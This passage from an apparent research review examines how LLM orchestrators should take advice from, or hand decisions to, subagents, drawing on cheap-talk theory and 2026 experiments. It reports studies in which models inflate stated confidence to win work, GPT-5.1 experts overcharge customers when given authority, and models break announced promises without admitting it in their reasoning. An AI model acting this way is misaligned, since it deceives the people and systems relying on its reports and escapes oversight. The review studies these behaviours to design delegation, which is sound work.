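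It is less clear that the models worked out the ranges themselves, since the formula is standard and probably appears in their training data. As a control, the researchers also specified two ranges too many, a number no equilibrium can have. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the instruction and stated a range from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages, while the other models did so in at most 2% of theirs. GPT-5.5 mostly returned labels such as "Interval 9", which fitted the impossible number.

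The researchers' software at first failed to detect the reasoning models' success. It took the first number in each message and used a single linear formula to convert it to an estimate of the state. This worked for bare numbers, but the hint led the models to use other formats. The software read "Interval 7" as 7, and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" as 0.51. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 had stated the exact seven-range equilibrium in 80% of its messages, but the software found two ranges and an information score of 0.170.

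A corrected version, which treated numbers, ranges and labels separately, produced six ranges and a score of 0.540. The researchers also checked the wording of each message, without estimating anything, to see whether it stated an equilibrium range that contained the state.

The main result doesn't depend on this correction, because nearly all the messages behind that result were bare numbers. But an orchestrator could make the same mistake when it reads a subagent's report and discard good information as noise. It can avoid this by asking for a single number on a fixed scale.

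### Why open exaggeration favours advice

Hasani Balyani and colleagues did not compare advice with authority, so this report derives that comparison from their result below. The comparison assumes the subagent recommends θ + *b* when it advises and reserves θ + *b* when it decides.

| What the orchestrator does with the advice | Loss under advice | Loss under authority |
|---|---|---|
| Knows *b* and subtracts it | 0 | *b*² |
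| Knows only the average bias *m* and subtracts that | *s*² | *m*² + *s*² |
| Follows the recommendation unchanged, with a known bias | *b*² | *b*² |
| Follows the recommendation unchanged, with a varying bias | *m*² + *s*² | *m*² + *s*² |

In this table, advice is never worse than authority, which reverses Dessein's ranking. It is better once the orchestrator has a reasonable estimate of the average bias. In the earlier example, where a subagent's bias is either 0.03 or 0.21 with equal odds, an orchestrator that subtracts the average of 0.12 from the advice has a loss of 0.0081, compared with 0.0225 under full authority and 0.0172 under the best cap.

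The models' messages didn't follow the formula perfectly, so even a well-calibrated reader would have lost something. If the reader's estimates are right on average, the sender's loss equals the reader's loss plus *b*². Subtracting *b*² from the median sender's loss in the experiment therefore approximates the reader's loss.

| Bias | Advice in equilibrium | Authority | Advice as the models gave it |
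|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | less than 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 0.0132 | 0.0016 | less than 0.0001 |
| 0.08 | 0.0263 | 0.0064 | 0.0011 |
| 0.12 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 | 0.0019 |

An orchestrator that corrects advice too much can still do worse than one that grants authority. If it subtracts *g* from a recommendation of θ + *b*, its loss is (*b* − *g*)². This is greater than *b*², the loss from granting authority, once *g* exceeds 2*b*. For example, subtracting 0.12 from the advice of a subagent whose bias is only 0.04 raises the loss from 0.0016 to 0.0064. An orchestrator that merely suspects a bias should make a small correction or none.

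In the experiment, the prompt stated the bias as a number. An orchestrator working with a real subagent would have to estimate the correction by comparing past recommendations with what the launches actually needed, and the subagent may not add the same amount each time.

### When would a model have a reason to be vague?

Vagueness did not benefit the sender in this experiment. The simulated reader learned from the messages how they related to the state, so it corrected for any constant exaggeration. At a bias *b* of 0.12, a sender that announced the state plus its bias would lose *b*², or 0.0144, while one that followed the equilibrium would lose 0.0496. The hint about the number of ranges raised the sender's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about what these models would do if vagueness benefited the sender.

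Exaggeration alone doesn't make advice worse than authority. Suppose a subagent learns that the orchestrator subtracts 0.12 and starts recommending θ + 0.24. The orchestrator then reserves θ + 0.12, which is what the subagent would have chosen with authority, so the subagent has no reason to exaggerate further. Advice becomes worse than authority when the messages lose information, because the orchestrator can't recover it by subtracting a number.

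*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) describes a game in which a user can complete a task alone with considerable effort or pay an AI agent a fee worth less than that effort to attempt it. The agent knows whether it is likely to succeed and reports high or low confidence. If hired, it earns the fee even if it fails, but a failure may damage its reputation and lose it the next job.

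The researchers gave a language model this role and told it its true chance of success, so any false report was a choice rather than a misjudgement. The model reported high confidence on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete and on 56% of those it would probably fail. If both kinds of task are equally common, its high-confidence reports are right 64% of the time and its low-confidence reports 96%.

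A user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of the possible gains from delegating. Even a user who knew exactly how the model reported would still incur 71% of that loss, because the model sent the same message for likely successes and likely failures.

The model bluffed less than the theory implies. When the only equilibrium was to always claim high confidence, it did so on 72% of the hard tasks. This restraint seems to have come more from underestimating how likely the user was to accept a confident report than from honesty. On average, the model put that chance at 68%, when the user was certain to accept. It chose the report that was more profitable under its own estimates 95% of the time.

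Arghal and colleagues then used real multiple-choice maths questions, without telling the model its chance of success, and let it report any level of confidence. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.096 outside the game and by twice as much, 0.192, inside it. The difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers also shrank, from 0.285 to 0.139. This made the reports less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, a problem that a reader could not fix by correcting for a uniform increase in confidence.

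An orchestrator creates a similar incentive if it assigns work to the subagent that reports the most confidence and the subagents' scores depend on getting work. The same thing can happen with facts, as it did in the version of Mahmud and colleagues' game that didn't allow checking. It is therefore risky to assume that a subagent will exaggerate transparently when its reward depends on being chosen or believed.

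### What training inside the game can teach

Programs that learn this game by playing it repeatedly can become strategically vague, though the eight models in the advice experiment had not trained this way. Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, simulated a sender and a receiver that learn by reinforcement and are much simpler than language models. Each keeps a table of how well every choice has worked in every situation, and it increasingly favours the choices that worked best.

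The two programs played a version of Crawford and Sobel's game with six possible states. Condorelli and Furlan tried 101 levels of bias and ran 1,000 simulations at each. Most pairs settled into an equilibrium, usually in fewer than a million plays. At intermediate biases, the messages carried about as much information as in the most or second most informative equilibrium, and the amount fell as the bias rose. Training a subagent this way could therefore make its advice coarse again, which would restore the case for granting it authority.

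The result changes if the receiver adapts much faster than the sender. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) model a case where only the sender learns by reinforcement, while the receiver always knows the sender's current habits and responds as well as it can. They prove that learning never settles on an equilibrium unless the bias is very small.

In the simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender used the same messages for all the highest states. It revealed nearly everything about lower states, but the meaning of each message kept changing as the sender started using messages for higher states to report lower ones. Both sides still did better than in the best equilibrium.

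A receiver could benefit from such messages only if it kept up with their changing meaning. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a receiver adapting more slowly than the sender would get less information, and that communication might even collapse into babbling. If so, a correction that an orchestrator estimated from last month's recommendations would no longer work.

A language model's weights usually stay fixed between versions, so its behavior should drift less than that of a program that learns continuously. A developer should still re-estimate the correction after every update. The developer can also avoid training the subagent in this game by rewarding it for accurate estimates rather than for the decisions the orchestrator makes after reading them.

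### Models that both diagnose and treat

The reversed ranking also assumes that a biased model would use authority to take its own preferred action. *Truthful AI Advisors* didn't test this, since its models only sent messages. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) provides some evidence from simulated markets in which GPT-5.1 played experts who, like doctors and mechanics, know more than their customers.

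In each market, four experts competed for four customers, whom GPT-5.1 also played. Half of the customers' problems were big and half were small. An expensive treatment, which cost the expert 6, solved both kinds, while a cheap one, which cost 2, solved only small problems. A solved problem was worth 10 to the customer, and a customer who stayed out of the market got 1.6. Customers who picked an expert had to accept the treatment and price that expert chose, so the experts had authority rather than just an advisory role.

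When no rules prevented it, experts told to maximize their own payoff and experts given no objective always planned to give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Telling experts to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer almost eliminated this behaviour. The call for honesty in *Truthful AI Advisors* had little effect, perhaps because it left the model's payoff formula unchanged, whereas the fairness instruction gave the experts a different goal. If so, an orchestrator would reduce a subagent's bias more by correcting its objective than by asking it to be honest.

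In markets that lasted one round, most customers did not buy. At the default experts' average prices of 5 and 8, a customer who paid the higher price for the cheap treatment would have lost 3 on average, so not buying was sensible. But customers also avoided the fair-minded experts, even though they would have gained 4 on average from honest treatment at those experts' average prices of 4 and 8. They did buy from experts told to maximize the combined payoff, who charged only 2 and 6. Erlei and Meub conclude that the customers responded to low prices and largely ignored the experts' incentives.

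Requiring experts to solve the customer's problem brought every customer into the market. This rule works like a delegation set because it rules out the most harmful choice, which is leaving a big problem unsolved, and lets the expert decide the rest. Experts without a social goal still overcharged, but this only moved money from customers to experts.

Longer relationships did not reliably make the experts honest. Over 16 rounds, competition lowered prices and nearly all customers entered, but experts without a social goal kept cheating. In the markets without rules, when customers could recognise individual experts, their combined income rose from 103 to 184 if the experts had no stated goal. If the experts were self-interested, it fell from 160 to 55, about half of what customers would have earned by staying out. In comparable experiments with people, reputation and rules that made the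 treatment visible helped more consistently.

These results support the assumption that a model with authority may use it to increase its own payoff, at least for GPT-5.1 in an abstract game. They also suggest that repeated interaction on its own offers little protection if the cheated party doesn't react.

### When models announce what they will do

Subagents may also tell each other their plans through cheap talk, or non-binding messages. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, studied this in 19,200 pairs of small models (7 to 9 billion parameters). Each pair played one of four games for ten rounds. The games ranged from the prisoner's dilemma to one in which the players' interests agreed, and the prompts presented each game in six settings, such as business or teamwork. In half of the pairs, each model sent a one-sentence message before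 every round.

The models changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Behaviour became steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and less steady in five. Mutual cooperation and average payoffs also rose.

Two of the four models account for most of the effect. Without messages, Qwen and Granite had switched actions in more than 90% of rounds, often alternating mechanically, so almost any influence that made them consistent would have helped. The drop was only 14.5 percentage points for Gemma and 8.3 for Falcon. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lore and Heydari, 2026), an earlier study of the same four models in the prisoner's dilemma, also found that the most erratic models gained the most.

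A model can behave more steadily and still break its promises. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine larger models in six games, each played once. In one, fishermen share a lake that collapses if their total catch is too large, leaving everyone with nothing. The prompt told the model which actions it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its actual choice.

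The models broke their announced promises in 56.6% of cases on average, with rates ranging from 29.4% for one Qwen model to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. They broke promises 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, but 38.4% of the time when their gain came at the group's expense. Most models seldom acknowledged in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise, so an orchestrator that searched that reasoning for signs of deception would miss many cases.

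Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements, so the models may have been less likely to keep to them than to promises of their own, if models treat the two differently. The researchers also prompted the models to maximize their payout. Even so, an announced plan is weak grounds for granting a subagent broad authority. If the launch subagent says it will reserve no more than 0.7, the orchestrator should have the permission system enforce that limit.

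## What happens when LLM systems take advice, and when they hand over decisions?

An orchestrator can lose good information even when its subagent has no reason to mislead it. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked language models to find lists of simple facts, such as the release years of five books. The orchestrator and its subagents ran on the same model and worked on the same request, so there was no obvious source of bias. In the theory, an unbiased subagent can report all its information, and the orchestrator loses nothing by asking for advice.

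In one arrangement, a single agent searched the web. Under forced delegation, the orchestrator couldn't search and had to send each fact to a subagent that could. Under optional delegation, it could also answer from memory. The orchestrator saw only the subagents' final answers, not the pages they came from. Four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model) looked up books, Nobel laureates' ages, economic growth rates and product launches. Some facts were from before the models' training cutoffs and others from after.

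| Arrangement | Accuracy on older facts | Accuracy on newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| No web access | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent with web access | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Delegation did little harm when the orchestrator might already have known the answer. On newer facts, which only the searcher could know, accuracy fell by 9 to 11 percentage points. The effect varied widely between models. GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth rates was 0.89 when it searched for itself and 0.35 under forced delegation, while the Qwen model did better with forced delegation in six of eight comparisons. The experiment tests the part of the theory about private information, and it suggests that information can be lost between two models even when there is no conflict between them.

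### Where the information went

Orchestrators tended to add details to the user's request before passing it to the subagent, and for unfamiliar items the details were often wrong. A user asked when *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, came out. GPT-5 asked its subagent about a Lord Huron song of the same name, and the subagent correctly gave the song's release year, 2015. When GPT-5 was forced to delegate and specified what kind of work a title was, it was right 93% of the time for older books and 6% of the time for new ones.

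A single agent can make the same mistake, but it sees the search results and can revise its guess. A subagent is more likely to treat the orchestrator's guess as part of the task. One subagent, told to find a film called *The Calamity Club*, answered 1913 even though its searches turned up the 2026 novel of that name three times.

Briefing the subagent was almost always worthwhile in the earlier analysis of what each side knows, because the orchestrator's private information was true. Here the orchestrator passed on false beliefs. Copying the user's exact words into the subagent's instructions would prevent this error but would also remove some useful hints. In another case, the orchestrator correctly added an author's name, which helped the subagent find the right book.

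More information was lost when subagents reported back. When a website refused access, a single agent received the error directly and could try elsewhere. An orchestrator received that information only if the subagent reported it, and sometimes sent the next subagent to the same site. Single agents answered about 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. The affected items may not have been equally hard in each arrangement, so lost error messages may explain only part of the gap.

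Stojanovska and colleagues then told subagents to report any page they couldn't open. When delegation was forced, GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth rates rose from 0.35 to 0.44, but gpt-oss-120b's fell from 0.73 to 0.64. Telling subagents to report failures appears to be a weak remedy, which fits the earlier finding that agents often claim to have read files they never opened.

Orchestrators also sometimes overruled subagents that were right. One subagent correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator decided on 2022, reasoning that "Subagent is wrong". Orchestrators overruled only 0.2% to 0.3% of correct answers, though. They challenged about 3% of all answers, so most of the answers they challenged seem to have been wrong. Much more often, they put off deciding and asked again, which they did after 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8%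 of those about newer ones.

The orchestrator usually adopted what these subagents returned, so they already had most of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. Giving them formal authority as well would have changed few answers, far fewer than asking them better questions would have.

Answers are harder to combine when they are more than single facts. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 tasks, including writing survey articles from subagents' drafts. A language model graded how well each orchestrator split the task, assigned the parts and combined the results. Orchestrators scored lowest overall on combining, and weaker models had particular trouble with it. The theory, however, assumes that the orchestrator makes the best possible use of whatever subagents tell it.

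### Teams that split the difference

A group of models may fail to use good advice even when told whose advice is good. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), four models held a four-round discussion and then took a majority vote. On five standard benchmarks, each team combined different models, so the best-informed member changed from question to question. In some runs, the researchers told the team which member that was.

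| Benchmark | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | Always using the best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

The paper's main result is that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member when nobody named the expert. With the expert named, the shortfall was 3.7% to 24.2%. Naming the expert helped a good deal on four of the benchmarks but never closed the gap.

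Telling the team who the expert was helped much less in exercises that psychologists devised for human teams. In one, a crew stranded on the moon has to rank 15 items by their usefulness for survival. One model, the expert, received NASA's reasoning about each item. The team's error was 79% larger than the expert's when the other models didn't know who the expert was, and 82% larger when they did. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is. The models in these exercises were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which are small and now old, so newer models may defer more readily.

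Pappu and colleagues looked for the reason in the transcripts. Typically, an expert explained why a heating unit didn't deserve a higher rank, and another member proposed a higher rank anyway as a compromise. Teams that compromised more had larger errors in the moon exercise (a correlation of 0.55) and in one about a student election (0.69). In a third exercise, about survivors of a yacht fire, the pattern was weaker and could have been due to chance. The gap also widened as teams grew from two members to eight.

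The same habit protected teams from sabotage. When the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to ruin the result, the team's ranking got only slightly worse.

The launch example shows why the two results go together. Suppose a subagent with a bias of 0.12 recommends θ + 0.12, and the orchestrator's own guess is 0.5. It puts a weight of *w* on the recommendation and 1 − *w* on its guess. Its average loss is then

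*w*²*b*² + (1 − *w*)²/12.

A saboteur would instead recommend 0 whenever the best level is above 0.5, and 1 whenever it is below.

| Weight on the recommendation | Loss with a biased subagent | Loss with a saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0144 | 0.5833 |
| 1/2 | 0.0244 | 0.2708 |
| 1/4 | 0.0478 | 0.1615 |
| 0 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

In a team of four that simply averages, an informed member gets a weight of 1/4. That weight more than triples the loss from a mildly biased adviser and cuts the loss from a saboteur by almost three quarters. An orchestrator that knows which of the two it has should not average.

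This also qualifies the case for advice from models that exaggerate openly, which assumed that the orchestrator subtracts the bias and otherwise follows the recommendation. If the orchestrator instead mixes the recommendation with its own guess, it has to give the recommendation a weight of at least 0.71 to do as well as it would by granting authority. For a subagent with a bias of only 0.04, the weight has to be at least 0.96. So the less biased the subagent is, the more the orchestrator loses by compromising instead of letting it decide.

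### When the supervisor can order a revision

Orchestrators that keep the authority to decide often use it to send work back. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested whether that power improves the work. Five models, acting as researcher, analyst, writer, critic and manager, produced a business report about a laptop from its specifications and customer reviews. In one version of the team, the manager could only comment. In the other, it could reject a colleague's work and order a revision, up to twice per report. Both versions covered the same 43 laptops, with the same models in the same roles.

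A panel of five language models rated the reports slightly more useful when the manager could only comment (4.72 out of 5) than when the manager could order revisions (4.62), and also found them clearer. Teams whose managers could order revisions used 51.5% more tokens, and their reports contained 53% more hedging words such as "may" and "could". Two human raters compared 20 pairs of reports and preferred the comment-only team's in 21 of 39 choices, which is too close to even to confirm the models' ratings.

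The writer's first draft was about the same in both teams. When the manager ordered changes, the writer typically kept 88% of the text and complied by adding qualifications, without reconsidering the analysis.

This is the most direct test of authority between language models, but the two teams also differed in what their managers saw. The manager that could order revisions read the whole record after every step, while the other saw only the latest piece of work. Agachan and colleagues recommend ordering a revision only when a check has failed. That seems sensible, but their experiment can't confirm it, because the specifications were the part of the report that a program could check, and 85 of the 86 reports already had them all right.

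The harm here came from how a model responds to criticism it can't use. The theory of vetoes describes a different problem, in which the subagent inflates its requests because it expects rejection. The writer didn't do this because it had no goal of its own.

### Handing single decisions to a specialist

An agent can hand over one recurring choice instead of a whole task. TypeSafe's model Jev is built for this. It receives a description of the situation and a fixed list of options, and returns a choice with probabilities. In *When Jev Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) assigned Jev individual decisions in the work of six general-purpose models, which they call hosts. The hosts answered questions about documents, edited spreadsheets and carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld.

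The largest gain was in ALFWorld, where a typical task is to find a knife, clean it and put it on a countertop. GPT-5.4 mini often found the right object and then put it down, or tried to clean it before reaching a sink.

| Who decides in ALFWorld | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, seeing the last two steps | 71.64% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, seeing the whole history | 79.85% |
| Jev decides where to search | 89.55% |
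| Jev also decides what to do with an object in hand | 97.01% |

Jev saw the whole history, while the host normally saw only two steps. As the second row shows, about 8 of the 25 percentage points gained with Jev came from seeing more history. The other 17 aren't purely due to better judgement, because the researchers also moved the guidance for these decisions from the host to Jev.

Stronger hosts did not benefit from handing over decisions. GPT-6.1 Sol completed every task when it saw the whole history, and 99.25% when Jev made the two decisions. The gains from handing over different decisions were also not additive. Handing over only the decisions about held objects left GPT-5.4 mini at 77.61%, slightly below its score with the full history. Handing over both the search and the decision to pick things up gave 82.09%, less than handing over the search alone. In one run, Jev led the agent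 to the alarm clock it needed and then repeatedly chose not to pick it up.

In the spreadsheet tasks, Jev could instead reject finished work and send it back. The researchers also had each host check its own work by the same procedure.

| Host | No added check | Host checks its own work | Jev checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 60.00% | 64.64% | 66.43% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78.93% | 75.36% | 76.43% |
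| DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 84.29% | 83.57% | 81.79% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 86.07% | 82.14% | 82.14% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 87.86% | 83.93% | 81.07% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 89.29% | 87.14% | 84.64% |

Jev's checks lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate by 6.79 points, and Sol's checks of its own work lowered it by 3.93, so most of the harm came from adding a check at all. Most of GPT-5.4 mini's gain also came from adding a check at all. For Sol, the difference between the two checkers is 8 tasks out of 280, so it may be partly due to chance.

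A check can help one host and hurt another even if it is equally accurate for both. Suppose it leads a host to fix 30% of its wrong answers and spoil 10% of its right ones. A host that is right 60% of the time gains 12 points from the fixes and loses 6 from the spoiled answers. One that is right 88% of the time gains 3.6 points and loses 8.8. A host that is right 75% of the time breaks even. These rates are invented, but the net effects they predict are within about 1.6 points of the measured effects of Jev's checks for all six hosts. In the traces, Jev rejected a GPT-5.4 mini spreadsheet with an unevaluated formula, and the host fixed it. Jev also rejected a spreadsheet of Sol's in which certain cells were blank on purpose, and Sol filled them with the word "Keep".

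On the document questions, GPT-5.4 mini got 20 of 133 right at first and 28 after the researchers added a step that recalculated its answers in code. A further check brought the total to 29, whether the host or Jev performed it. Without the intermediate step, the researchers would have credited the checker with all nine additional correct answers.

These results concern competence and leave out bias. They fit the simplest part of the theory, in which the party that would make smaller errors should decide. Wu and colleagues also found that better results don't always come with less work for the host. Handing over the two ALFWorld decisions cut GPT-5.4 mini's token use per task from 88,650 to 12,530, while Jev used another 36,070. Having Jev check spreadsheets nearly doubled the host's token use, from 26,400 to 51,000.

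### The same model as an adviser

*Good Judgment, Bad Advice* (Vats, 2026) gave Jev a more limited role. A Claude Sonnet 5.5 agent worked on command-line tasks, and at set moments Jev could suggest that it investigate, recover from an error or verify its work. Each suggestion was a fixed message with no details. At the same kinds of moment, a control group received placebo advice drawn at random in proportions based on Jev's earlier choices.

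The agent passed 73.0% of its attempts both with and without Jev's advice, but the average cost of an attempt was 19% higher with the advice. With random advice it passed 71.4%, at about the same cost as with no advice. There were only 21 tasks, so the experiment could have missed a benefit or harm of several percentage points. The increase in cost is better established, as it appeared in 15 of the 21 tasks.

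Jev's judgement was still informative. Vats later replayed to it 53 moments at which the agent, working without advice, had wanted to stop. On average, Jev put the chance that the work was finished at 50%, although 87% of those runs passed. But 23 of the 24 runs it rated at 50% or higher passed, compared with 23 of the 29 it rated lower. A steady underestimate like this resembles a recommendation of θ + *b*, because a reader who knows its size can correct for it. In the replay, Jev chose verification for all 29 lower-rated runs, although only 6 of them had failed. In the live runs, the program acted on Jev's choices without correcting for the underestimate. Even a good correction would have helped little here, because the work was usually right.

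A model's value as an adviser can also differ from its value as a decision-maker. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) reports that decision models could recognize the value of actions they had overlooked when acting, but only when they saw the whole sequence of events. An orchestrator that wants advice before it acts can show the adviser only the steps so far, so a model that reviews finished work well may still give poor advice partway through a task.

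### One model as adviser and delegate, with people in charge

The closest direct comparison of advice and authority puts people in the orchestrator's place. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a bargaining game in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. Each group played three games, and Gemini 2.5 Flash helped in a different way in each. As an adviser, it proposed a move that the player could change. As a coach, it commented on a move the player had drafted. As a delegate, it moved for the player, who had no veto. Players could decline the help on any turn.

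The researchers measured each group's gains as a fraction of the most it could have gained. Groups in an earlier experiment without AI had averaged 0.537. The delegate raised this by 0.084, the coach by 0.026 and the adviser by 0.006. Only the delegate's effect was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correction for three comparisons (*p* = 0.10). Players nonetheless preferred the adviser, with 44% saying they would choose it for another game and 19% choosing the delegate.

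Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". Players asked the adviser for help with 55% of their offers and changed 29% of its proposals, more often making the trade smaller than larger. Many people also prefer even swaps, which can mean missing out on gains.

The data on individual trades only partly fit this explanation. Accepted offers that came from the AI created about the same joint gain in both conditions, 3.20 with the adviser and 3.29 with the delegate. The difference was bigger for offers that players made without help, which created 2.68 in the adviser games and 3.11 in the delegate games. The delegate's offers may have encouraged everyone to trade more boldly. Or the better bargainers may have been more likely to play for themselves when the alternative was a delegate they couldn't control. The study can't separate these explanations.

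As a test of the theory, the experiment varies the adviser's authority while holding its competence constant. It doesn't vary bias, since the model always tried to increase its own player's gains. If players also cared about fairness, they had a goal the model lacked, but the experiment didn't measure how much fairness mattered to them.

Some of the human results probably don't carry over to an orchestrator. Players spent about 10 of their 60 seconds per turn waiting for the model's advice, which left less time to consider it, while the delegate simply moved. Several players said they liked to stay in control, and there is little reason to assume a language model gets the same satisfaction from deciding. Models' stated attitudes are an unreliable guide here. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that models rated human experts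 as more trustworthy than algorithms, but their biases weren't consistent when they had to bet on one or the other.

Models also seem to dilute good advice, because Pappu's teams of models did so with no timer and nothing obvious to gain from control. A developer can measure this by running the same subagent as both adviser and decision-maker, and counting how often the orchestrator's changes improve on the subagent's recommendation. This doesn't require asking the orchestrator about its preferences.

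### Whether a model acts or asks

A subagent with tools often determines how much authority it has, because it chooses when to stop and ask. Pochampally (2026) studied this choice in *DelegationBench*, using ten models and 156 short scenarios. Each scenario contained a user's instruction and a proposed action, and the model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. The scenarios involve a user and an agent, but an orchestrator that relies on its subagents to consult it faces the same problem.

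Models were much more likely to take an action when the user had asked for it. For example, they might move a meeting when told "Move Project Sync to 3 PM", but seldom when asked to review the calendar for conflicts. When the user had not asked for the action, the share of trials in which a model acted was 78 to 100 percentage points lower. Making the action irreversible, for example by deleting a file permanently instead of moving it to the trash, lowered the share by only 17 to 63 points, and raising the stakes lowered it by 0 to 65 points.

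The format of the question also mattered. Pochampally gave the models the same decision in five equivalent formats, such as a menu with the options in a different order. The share of trials in which Claude Opus 4.8 acted varied by 4.2 percentage points across the formats, while for the small open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B it varied by 52.5 percentage points. A developer who changes a subagent's prompt for an unrelated reason may therefore change how much the subagent decides alone.

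All ten models also asked less often when they had to do the work than when they judged a proposed action. A second test gave them 48 of the scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools and a way to ask the user questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had chosen to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements, but it stopped to ask in only 4.2% of the tasks. The second test also hid the proposed action and never mentioned permission, so tool use may not be the only cause. Even so, a subagent's answers to "Would you ask first?" aren't a reliable forecast of what it will do.

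Written rules worked much better. Three of the models applied an explicit policy about when to act and when to ask with 97.3% to 100% accuracy, and their few errors were unnecessary questions. In the theory's terms, the models stayed inside the delegation set when the developer specified it, but did worse when they had to infer its limits.

When a subagent asks a question, the reply has to answer it. After a "yes" to a simple request for permission, models went ahead in 117 of 120 cases. When the question was about timing, they went ahead in only a third of cases, because "yes" didn't answer it. If an orchestrator approves requests automatically, a subagent that asked about timing could get stuck.

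### Bias and authority in the same experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied both bias and authority among language models. Most of the studies above vary what a model knows or how capable it is. Hasani Balyani and colleagues varied the bias but tested only advice, and Agachan and colleagues varied authority in a team with a common goal. *The Delegation Dilemma* (2026) comes close because its language-model agents can hand their decisions to self-interested centres and leave if a centre exploits them. But it studies how such centres form and use their power, not whether asking them for advice would work better. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) examines whether an agent will go to the effort of finding information that mainly helps a teammate, and varies neither bias nor authority.

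The missing experiment would be fairly simple to run with the server reserve. A subagent would see the best reserve level and have a bias of 0, 0.04 or 0.12. In half the runs it would set the reserve itself, and in the other half it would advise an orchestrator that sets it. With a bias of 0.12, advice should do better if the subagent exaggerates openly and the orchestrator corrects for it well. Authority should do better if the subagent's advice is as vague as the theory predicts, or if the orchestrator picks a level halfway between the advice and its own guess.

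Some runs should bias the subagent through training or a reward, and others through a sentence in the prompt, because a subagent that has only read about its bias may report it more openly than one that has learned to benefit from it.
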